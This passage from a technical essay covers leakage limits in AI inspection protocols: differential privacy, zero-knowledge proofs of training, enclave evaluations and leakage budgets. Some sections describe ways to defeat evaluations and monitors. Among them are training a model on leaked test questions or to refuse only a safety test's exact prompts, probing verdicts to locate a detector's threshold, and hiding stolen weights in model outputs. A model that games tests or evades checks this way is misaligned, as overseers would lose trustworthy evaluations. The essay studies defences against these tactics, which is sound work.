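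A more serious weakness is that the limit applies only to average leakage. For the earlier question of whether the model has exactly 126 layers, the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) has a variance of only 0.005, so a limit of 0.1 nats requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. An inspector could easily tell 1 from 0 through that noise, and would learn the exact layer count if the answer were 1.

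Xiao and Devadas calculate that with 100 equally likely secrets, a limit of 1 nat could let an adversary's chance of guessing correctly rise from 1% to 36%. A min-capacity of 1 nat would allow a rise to only 2.7%.

The guarantee also depends on the chosen distribution. It must be recalculated for an adversary who knows more, as Xiao and Devadas acknowledge, so the unknown prior is again a problem. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) likewise limits its guarantee to one kind of attack, guessing whether a given person's data was in the training set.

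Plain rounding can do as well without these assumptions. If the example model's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.86 and 1.96, the formula above requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.025 to limit the leak to one bit. Reporting only which half of the range contains the loss also leaks at most one bit, whatever the observer believed beforehand, and the midpoint of that half is always within 0.025 of the loss.

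If the two sides use noise, the inspector needs evidence that the developer added it properly. Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *PAC to the Future*, built zero-knowledge proofs that a server calculated and applied the right noise while keeping its parameters secret. They tested them on simple machine-learning methods and database statistics. Their design assumes a client who tries to learn as much as possible but follows the protocol, which a hostile inspector might not do.

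### Proving that training was private

Some zero-knowledge proofs show that the training itself was differentially private, meaning that the finished model reveals little about any one person whose data the developer used, such as a hospital patient. This guarantee doesn't hide the developer's own secrets from an inspector.

The usual method for training a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each step, the program calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set size, adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the changes and uses the result to update the weights. The noise makes the model worse, so a developer has a motive to leave it out.

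*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that a training algorithm can pass any black-box audit and still contain a backdoor that outputs the training data, so testing the finished model can't rule one out.

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) therefore has the developer prove that it followed DP-SGD at every step. The developer and the auditor create the seed for the noise jointly, as they would for random sampling, but the developer keeps its share secret so that the auditor never learns the seed. The same method could supply the coin flip for a noisy verdict. The team trained an image classifier to 91% accuracy with a certified ε of 0.55 in about 100 hours.

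Like other proofs of training, this one makes optimiser settings public, including the learning rate and batch size.

Later systems have less overhead. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues) combines the proofs for every training step into a single proof of 3 to 4 kilobytes, which anyone can check in 2 to 5 milliseconds. Producing that proof still takes longer as the amount of data grows. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at more than 1,000 times for a model of just 10 million weights. It proposes instead that ordinary AI chips do most of the computation while an enclave on the main processor adds the noise and repeats randomly chosen calculations. This made training on language tasks 4.4% to 14.9% slower. The method can miss occasional cheating, though in the paper's tests forging fewer than 50 steps brought the trainer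 little or no benefit. It also inherits the enclave's weaknesses.

Further processing can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee, so if a model is trained with differential privacy, a check that reads only the final weights reveals no more about a single training sequence than the weights do. The guarantee doesn't cover checks that read the training data directly. Few frontier developers are likely to accept the loss of capability, however, since Sinha and McKenna found VaultGemma, which was trained this way, about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier.

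## Protecting the inspector's tests from the developer

An inspection can also reveal the inspector's secrets to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators' secrets include test questions that no model has seen. They call protecting both sides "mutual privacy".

### What the inspector wants to hide

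The inspector can list and measure these secrets in the same way as the developer.

| Inspector's secret | What the developer could do with it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test questions of 100 tokens each | train the model on them | 1.7 million bits |
| Answer key for 1,000 questions with four options | raise the score without improving the model | 2,000 bits |
| Seed that selects the data samples | keep forbidden data out of the sample | 128 bits |
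| Detection threshold, to two decimals | rewrite forbidden text until it scores just below | 6.7 bits |
| Whether the inspector knows about a hidden data centre | move the work elsewhere | 1 bit |

Some tests are themselves dangerous. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that running a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may require knowledge of those weapons.

Intelligence is especially hard to use without revealing it. Suppose an informant says that one batch out of a million contains forbidden data, and the inspector adds it to a random sample of 3,000. A random sample alone would include that batch 0.3% of the time. A developer that had put the chance of an informant at 1% should raise it to 77% after seeing the batch in the sample. The protected computer should therefore hide the sampled positions from the developer too. Requiring purely random samples would also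 avoid the leak, but then the inspector couldn't act on the tip.

### Why a leaked test stops working

A test uses a small number of questions to estimate how a model would do on a much larger number. If a model can answer 60% of such questions but has memorised the answers to half the test, it will score about 80%. A developer could also train a model to refuse the exact requests in a safety test, but the model might still help someone who worded them differently. Harack calls this "teaching to the test" and warns that a developer could obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

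Leaks can also be accidental. When an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the questions go to the developer's servers and may end up in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models, and another that found leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models.

### What scores and verdicts give away

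A developer can exploit a test without seeing it. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result. If 27 equally good models had independent random errors of 1.3 percentage points, the highest score would typically be 2.6 points too high.

Answers can also reveal how a detector works. A digital watermark is a faint signal in a picture or recording. *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (Kalker, Linnartz and Van Dijk, 1998) explains that a watermark should be easy for a machine to detect but hard to remove without a secret parameter. A typical detector measures how well a picture matches a secret pattern and answers "yes" above a threshold. If a picture is close to the threshold, tiny changes can flip the answer, and the flips gradually reveal the pattern. If the pattern has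 a plus or minus for each of a million pixels, learning all of it takes at least a million yes-or-no answers, though a rough estimate takes fewer.

An inspector's data classifier has a similar boundary. A developer who had the classifier and lacked only its two-decimal threshold could find the threshold with seven answers. *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (Venkatesan and Jakubowski, 2016) proposes a detector that uses secret coin flips to choose different parts of the data to test, then takes the median result. This makes answers near the boundary harder to interpret, but it also makes verdicts on borderline cases depend partly on chance.

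Cryptographers met a related problem in outsourced computation, where a client wants to confirm a worker's answer without repeating the work. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) begins with a simple method in which the client calculates the answer to a test input beforehand, then sends the test and real inputs in random order. If the two look alike, a worker who falsifies one answer has a 50% chance of choosing the test and getting caught. With ten encrypted copies of the real input and ten test inputs, a worker must falsify all the copies and none of the tests to cheat undetected, and the chance of guessing that split is 1 in 184,756.

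Preparing such secrets takes a lot of computation, so a client would like to reuse them. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno made this possible by having the worker compute on encrypted data. But Chung and colleagues warn that the scheme is guaranteed to be sound only while the worker doesn't learn that the client has rejected an answer. Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan, in *How to Delegate and Verify in Public*, call this the rejection problem. A cheating worker can get false answers accepted after seeing a polynomial number of verdicts, which cryptographers consider feasible.

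For a simple inspection, we can easily estimate how many pass-or-fail verdicts a developer would need to find the hidden tests. If the inspector hides ten tasks with known answers among 1,000 and uses the same ten every time, there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. Finding the right set takes at least 78 verdicts, and repeated halving would take about 100. Many of those verdicts would be fails, and each fail would lead to an investigation, so a developer under a treaty could hardly get that far. A company selling computing time online would risk much less by failing.

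Chung and colleagues suggest either keeping the verdict secret or repeating the setup after a rejection. The second option suits inspections better, because the developer can tell from an investigation that it failed. Parno and colleagues avoid the problem by using a public key and fresh random numbers for each task, so old verdicts contain nothing useful for the next task.

Exact scores reveal a test much faster than verdicts do. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes an attack on a contest to sort 512 medical images into three categories. Contestants could submit predictions five times a day, and the website returned their loss on the whole test. Whitehill chose the predicted probabilities so that each possible set of labels for a few images would produce a different loss, which revealed the correct labels. Whitehill then repeated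 this for the next few images.

After 98 submissions, Whitehill knew all 512 labels and ranked fourth out of 848 contestants without training a classifier. When the organisers calculated the final ranking on a larger test, three-quarters of it new, Whitehill dropped to 225th. The labels contained 812 bits, so each score leaked about 8.3 bits on average. A pass-or-fail verdict leaks at most one bit, so learning the labels from such verdicts would have taken at least 812 submissions, or more than five months at five a day.

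### The Ladder mechanism

Even random guesses can produce a misleading score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who submits k random sets of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score no worse than chance, and combines them by majority vote. On a leaderboard with n hidden labels, the combined set beats chance by an amount that grows with √(k/n), but does no better than chance on new data.

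Their solution is the Ladder mechanism mentioned earlier, which withholds small improvements. The organisers choose a step size η. If a submission's error rate is lower than the best released so far by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. After t submissions, the released rate Rₜ satisfies

Pr[|lowest true error rate − Rₜ| > ε + η] ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

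The true error rate is the one a submission would have on unlimited new data. The guarantee holds no matter how contestants use earlier scores to design later submissions. With ε and η both at 5 percentage points, a test of 51,000 questions has less than a 1% chance of an error above 10 points across 1,000 submissions. A million submissions would require only about 60% more questions.

The proof also gives an upper bound on leakage, because it counts the possible sequences of released scores. In this example, all 1,000 scores together can reveal at most about 358 bits about the test. An ordinary leaderboard that reports scores to five decimal places could reveal up to 16,600 bits.

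These are worst-case figures, and a smaller test may do well in practice. Blum and Hardt ran an experiment with 4,000 labels, in which the attack produced only a small bias under a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. They also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a photography contest, and the rankings hardly changed.

The guarantee weakens if one contestant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An inspector should therefore treat a developer and its subsidiaries as one contestant.

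The Ladder also hides declines that a safety inspector particularly needs to see, because the released score stays the same when a new model does worse than the last one. The protected computer could send the inspector a verdict on every model and give the developer only the Ladder score, but the developer would still have to learn of a fail eventually.

### Letting the developer read the program

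The developer has to read the verification program to make sure it contains no hidden probe for the layer count or another secret. But a developer who has the program can also run it privately on its own data, as often as it likes, until it finds a way to pass, however strictly official verdicts are limited.

One solution is to publish the method and draw random samples only after the developer has committed to its records. This works well for compute limits and replay, because knowing the method doesn't help the developer predict which steps the program will check. Forbidden text is harder to catch this way, because the developer can reword it to pass a known classifier or a fixed list of patterns.

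Test questions suit a different arrangement, in which the code is public but the questions are secret. The developer can confirm that the program only loads questions, runs the model, and counts correct answers. However, the hidden questions could probe for confidential information, such as whether the developer trained on a certain book. The program should therefore release only a verdict or one rounded score.

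A third party could read the questions and confirm that they cover the agreed subject. This protects the developer without showing it the test, but the inspector has to trust that party with the questions. Few intelligence services would agree to that if the questions drew on their sources.

Delaying verdicts, or combining many into one, slows down a developer who is trying to learn the test. If the developer received one verdict every three months, getting the seven verdicts needed to find the threshold would take almost two years. But an honest developer would also have to wait up to three months to learn about a mistake.

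The inspector can instead retire each test after use. Old verdicts then reveal little about the next test, and the inspector can publish the old questions, unless they contain dangerous knowledge, so the developer can judge whether they were fair. But monthly tests of 1,000 questions would require 12,000 new questions a year, and differences in difficulty between tests would make scores harder to compare.

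Public code with fresh random samples is probably enough to check compute limits. Secret questions that the inspector uses only once seem better for testing a model's abilities, although they take work to write.

### The OpenMined demonstration

OpenMined's 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute combined shared code with private data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the pilot. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its secret ones. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip and an AMD processor, both in confidential mode, in Microsoft's cloud.

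Each organisation kept its files on its own server and gave the other a mock version in the same format. A researcher used the mock files to write the evaluation code. Both sides then read and signed all the code, and could check the enclave's attestation. The real files went to the enclave encrypted. The researcher who had proposed the test received the results, and the enclave shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent most of the time agreeing on what to run, even though the test was tiny.

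Harack's claim that the partners' approach could work at scale today seems optimistic, because neither side had a real secret at stake and the researcher could see the model's full architecture. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list larger clusters as future work and warn that the timing of communication between chips could leak secrets. Harack concedes that current confidential computing might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

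### Trials in 2026

In June 2026, the think tank Pour Demain reported a trial that gave an auditor access to a model's internal calculations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), which comes from the company that supplied the platform, reports that the trial ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Confidential mode slowed the model by 33% during the audit, compared with 6.7% in normal use. The audit software had to send the chips many more separate instructions, and confidential mode encrypts the link that carries them.

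A trial announced in August was the first to use real secrets on both sides. The evaluation institute AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a leaked benchmark to an exam whose questions a student has already seen.

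The test with AVERI used an H100 and an Intel processor with TDX in Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. AVERI decrypted the responses for its staff to grade, so it received the full responses rather than just a verdict. At 17 bits per token, 1,000 responses of 200 tokens each could carry 3.4 million bits. That would be too much for a secret model, though it matters little for one that anyone can already query.

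The prompts were also less protected because Google owned the model, ran the data centre and provided the service that verified the attestation. An evaluator had to trust Google not to attack the hardware, and physical attacks on TDX were already public. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Google's verification service requires more trust in the company, and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact build of the operating system.

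Their method also lets each side hide parts of its code. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. In the AVERI trial, some of Google's code relied on proprietary functions that AVERI could not inspect or check against such a list, and AVERI accepted this.

A complete check would protect the inspector's prompts better than the developer's secrets. It would stop Google's hidden code from sending the prompts out of the enclave. But an inspector's hidden code could still count a model's layers with ordinary arithmetic and change the verdict based on the count. A ban on network functions wouldn't stop this leak, because the inspector is supposed to receive the verdict.

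## Adding up a leakage budget

To get a leakage budget, the developer has to list every limit from the earlier steps in one table and add them up. The example below is an illustrative protocol that no government has agreed to, but each part uses a method already described.

### One year of monthly checks

Two rival governments agree to check the example run for a year. Once a month, computers in a guarded evaluation room replay a million tokens of the run, scan 3,000 random pieces of its training data, and compare its compute with a limit set before training. They release a single result, which is "pass", "fail" or "error". An error means the computers disagreed or weren't ready in time, and comes without an explanation. The first fail or the third error ends the routine checks and starts an investigation with its own budget.

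Every result goes out at six in the evening. The December check also runs a benchmark and releases the score as a whole percentage. The developer places the run in one of three job classes, and the class fixes the duration, chips, memory and data volume of every check. This run is in the largest class, where each check lasts 15 minutes. The inspector also receives one salted hash a day.

| What the inspector can observe | Bound | Assumption | Status |
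|---|---|---|---|
| Month of the first fail, if any | 3.7 bits (13 possibilities) | one combined verdict per check | proved |
| Months with errors, up to the third | 8.2 bits (299 possibilities) | no error codes | proved |
| Release time | 0 bits | a late result counts as an error | proved |
| Job class | 1.6 bits (3 possibilities) | the class never changes | proved |
| Benchmark score | 6.7 bits (101 possibilities) | one release, in whole percentages | proved |
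| Limits and questions | 0 bits | the treaty sets them without using the developer's plans | proved |
| Daily hashes | 0 bits | fresh 256-bit salts, fixed schedule and length | proved only if the hash function is secure |
| Power, radio and sound from the room | 10.8 bits | at most 0.001 bits per second during checks | estimated |
| Data taken in a break-in | no bound | guards and hardware hold | missing |
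| What visiting inspectors see and hear | no bound | escorts and staff are careful | missing |

The rows with proved limits add up to 20.2 bits, and including the estimated row brings the total to 31 bits. On the earlier 10-kilohertz power cable, meeting that estimate would require any hidden signal to be 14 million times weaker than the noise, so the estimate is an engineering target, not a measurement. The last two rows have no numbers, so the total excludes them. The developer can therefore claim a limit of about 20 bits only for the agreed outputs, not for everything a spy could learn.

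In an ordinary year, the agreed outputs would reveal much less. If an observer is already 90% sure of twelve passes, seeing them reveals 0.15 bits. If the observer also knows the job class and considers ten benchmark scores equally likely, the score reveals another 3.3 bits.

### When adding is valid

The first two rows, the job class and the score can together produce at most

13 × 299 × 3 × 101 = 1,177,761

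different combinations, and log₂ of this number is 20.2. Adding the bits is the same as multiplying the numbers of possibilities. This works even if the outputs depend on one another, because dependence can only rule out combinations. Here, no error can follow a fail, so the first two rows have 597 possible combinations instead of 3,887, and the exact limit is 17.5 bits.

Adding the capacities of noisy outputs is less safe because the sum can be too low. In the earlier example, where a coin toss might reverse the verdict, the verdict and the coin each had a capacity of zero but together revealed one bit. Counting possibilities would have given a safe limit of two bits. The row for stray signals gives a noisy capacity, so adding it is valid only if the noise is independent of everything else the inspector sees. That row also limits average leakage, a weaker guarantee than the other rows give.

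If a treaty covers several unrelated training runs, the maximum total leakage is the sum of the maximums for each run. Kawamoto and colleagues show that when two channels have separate secrets as inputs, their capacities add up exactly.

The same counting rule works for a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers someone who hides stolen weights in the tokens a model sends out. At each position t, a verifier accepts only a set Aₜ of sufficiently likely tokens, so the whole answer can carry at most

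Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits,

where |Aₜ| is the number of tokens in the set. This holds for any way of hiding data in the tokens, although the paper expects real leaks to be much smaller.

### How three figures reveal a design

Suppose another protocol publishes three figures about the example run, whose million training steps are already public.

| Published figure | Bits | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
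| 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per step, on average | 8.1 | total compute, but a model size anywhere from 99 billion to 1.6 trillion weights |
| 15.6 million tokens per step, on average | 9.2 | total number of tokens |
| Final loss of 1.89 | 3.5 | a rough estimate of compute |

The total is 20.8 bits, almost the same as for the monthly checks. But dividing the compute figure by six times the data figure gives 406 billion weights, accurate to within about 2%. The rival then knows both the size of the model and the amount of data, and no longer has to guess how the developer divided its compute between them.

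This makes the loss much more informative. For a model of this size and this much data, the corrected scaling law predicts a loss of 1.89, so the developer's methods look ordinary by that standard. If the published loss had been 1.87, the rival could have concluded that the developer had methods worth about seven times as much compute, which none of the three figures would have shown alone. The rival would first have to fit the scaling law to the same test text and tokeniser.

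The developer should also check what an observer could calculate by combining the outputs. One way is to give all the outputs to analysts who don't know the secrets and ask them to reconstruct the run. Daley wants similar tests with repeated queries and outside data, because even simple compliance reports may reveal a laboratory's schedule when combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring.

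### A careless version of the same protocol

In a careless version, the inspector gets a verdict for every sample, chooses a new compute limit each month, sees exact finishing times, and receives plain hashes of short files. The checks also continue after one fails.

| Choice | Careful version | Careless version |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 3.7 bits | 36,000 bits |
| Finishing times, to the second | 0 bits | 118 bits |
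| Separate hashes of the architecture, optimiser settings and data mixture | 0 bits | 97 bits |
| Compute limits | 0 bits | 0 extra bits |
| Errors, job class and benchmark score | 16.5 bits | 16.5 bits |
| Total | 20.2 bits | about 36,200 bits |

Combining the verdicts removes more than 99% of the bits. But salting the hashes may prevent more harm, because anyone with the unsalted hashes could recover all three files by guessing, even if every program worked as intended. The 36,000 bits are mostly unused capacity, which becomes dangerous if someone plants a leak in the verification program.

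Letting the inspector choose the compute limits adds nothing to the total, since each answer is still just "yes" or "no". But by choosing them, an inspector who started in January could find the run's compute to two digits by September. Salts and fixed limits also take almost no effort, so a developer with little time should start with them.

### Judging a claimed bound

A developer who receives someone else's figure should ask what it leaves out:

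- Does it cover every session for as long as the secret matters?
- Does it add up what all inspectors learn, including those who might share their results?
- Does it count errors, refusals and missing answers as outputs?
- Does it include the timing, size and order of the outputs?
- Does it include the values that the inspector needs to know beforehand, such as limits and public inputs?

Rowstron's limit of 80 bits counts all four permitted answers, but covers only one session and leaves out timing. The formula above for model answers has no term for timing either.

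The last question matters most for zero-knowledge proofs. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of proving that a secret molecule has certain properties in a laboratory test. The proof is meant to hide the molecule, but the claimed properties are public, so the budget should include them if they would help a competitor.

Chrome is a useful test case because Google gave it a leakage budget measured in bits. Its Select URL feature lets a company choose which of several pages to show a user, based on the user's activity on other sites, without reading that data. According to Google's *Select URL overview*, each company's site gets 12 bits a day, and a choice among n pages uses log₂ n bits, so a choice among eight pages uses 3. If too few bits are left, Chrome shows a default page. Chrome deducts bits from this daily budget only if the user follows a link from the chosen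 page, and following one from a default page uses 1 bit.

The design handles missing answers well, because the default page also counts against the budget. It also limits some collusion, since all the companies on one page share a limit of 12 bits per page load. But the budget renews daily, so one company could use up to 4,380 bits in a year. That might be acceptable for advertising, where a user's interests change, but an inspector with the same allowance could learn an architecture many times over, because the architecture stays fixed.

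### Signs of overspending

An honest compliance question usually has a predictable answer, because both sides expect a pass. An inspector searching for a secret needs questions with uncertain answers, so if the developer finds that about half of the proposed limits would produce a fail, the inspector may be searching for one. Small changes to a limit, repeated "bug fixes" and requests for more digits are also suspicious.

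The developer can keep a private list of the values an observer would still consider possible. In the opening example, two verdicts used at most two bits of capacity but reduced the possible compute figures from 270 to five. The developer would have noticed the problem earlier from this list than from the running total of bits. As with refusals, though, if the developer objected only to limits near the true figure, the objections would reveal it.

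An unusual number of errors is another sign. If each monthly check has a 2% chance of an honest error, the chance of three or more in a year is only 0.15%, so a third error is good grounds for an investigation. With 100 monitored runs, however, at least one would reach three errors by accident about one year in seven. Investigators should also look at where the errors occur. If they happen mainly when the program reads one file, someone may be using them to signal its contents.

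### When the budget runs out

If all checks ended when the budget ran out, the developer could then break the rules unobserved. Giving every later check a default answer wouldn't work either, since a default pass could hide a violation and a default fail would treat an honest developer as a violator.

Reserving enough of the budget for the routine checks would be better. In the example, the governments could agree on 40 bits, keep 31 for the monthly protocol and leave 9 for extra questions. Once the inspector had used those 9 bits, the monthly checks would continue, but another question would need both governments' approval. If there was strong evidence of a violation, a third party could examine the details and report one verdict.

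Some secrets last for years, so the budget shouldn't fully reset each January. Five years of the example protocol could reveal 101 bits through the proved rows alone, slightly more than the 100-bit cap considered earlier. When the two sides renew the agreement, they should subtract from the new budget what earlier checks could have revealed about secrets still in use.

### Existing numerical limits

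No arms-control treaty or agreed AI inspection system appears to have set a total leakage budget in bits. Arms-control negotiators have instead argued over the number of inspections, as they did before the 1963 test-ban treaty. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage to allow for technical failures and retries.

The closest official figures are in the US Defense Department's old criteria for secure computers, which limit how fast a covert channel may leak. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* considers a rate above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers a rate below 1 bit per second acceptable in most uses, and says systems should be able to audit channels that may exceed one bit every ten seconds. A later manual, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, recommends practices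 for analysing such channels.

These limits would be far too loose for an evaluation room. At 1 bit per second, twelve 15-minute checks a year could leak 10,800 bits, and the architecture could leak in only 41 seconds. Even at one bit every ten seconds, the checks could leak 1,080 bits a year.

Browser developers came closer to a total budget, but with little success. Google's *Privacy Budget* proposed a cap on everything a website could learn about a user, but according to its own page, no browser has implemented it. In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire Select URL and most of its related advertising tools, citing low adoption, according to PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails*.

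### How much leakage an agreement can accept

Cankaya holds that practically no leakage to the inspector is tolerable. For a shared data centre, Scher and Thiergart require that leaks of sensitive information, such as weights or architecture, be highly unlikely. They suggest that on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world would help. Harack is more optimistic and argues that new verification tools could make AI agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets.

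Daley considers some leakage unavoidable and warns that a rival may keep today's reports and analyse them later with better AI. Counting the possible outputs gives a limit that covers part of this risk, because no future system can extract more than 20.2 bits from outputs with at most 1,177,761 possible combinations. The estimate of zero leakage from salted hashes is less certain to last, since someone may eventually break the hash function.

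Political scientists have studied the same conflict in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a deal between a state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating, but it must not give the monitoring state too large a military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states can't make a lasting deal.

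In their account, for example, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. By contrast, the most successful arms limits between the world wars covered large warships, which countries could monitor through espionage without inspections.

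The two sides of the AI dispute disagree less than they seem to. Cankaya's system releases verdicts and allows a limited number of faults, so its outputs can't have zero capacity. Zero is a sensible target for information that nobody agreed to release, such as a radio signal from the evaluation room. But it can't apply to the verdict, because the inspector would learn nothing from a verdict that was always the same.

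Leaking up to 20 bits seems acceptable in exchange for an agreement that prevents a dangerous race, provided the programs can't select which secrets those bits reveal. It would be a bad trade for a developer whose main secret is whether one unpublished idea works, because a single bit can reveal that. Such a developer should insist on programs that can't read anything about the idea.
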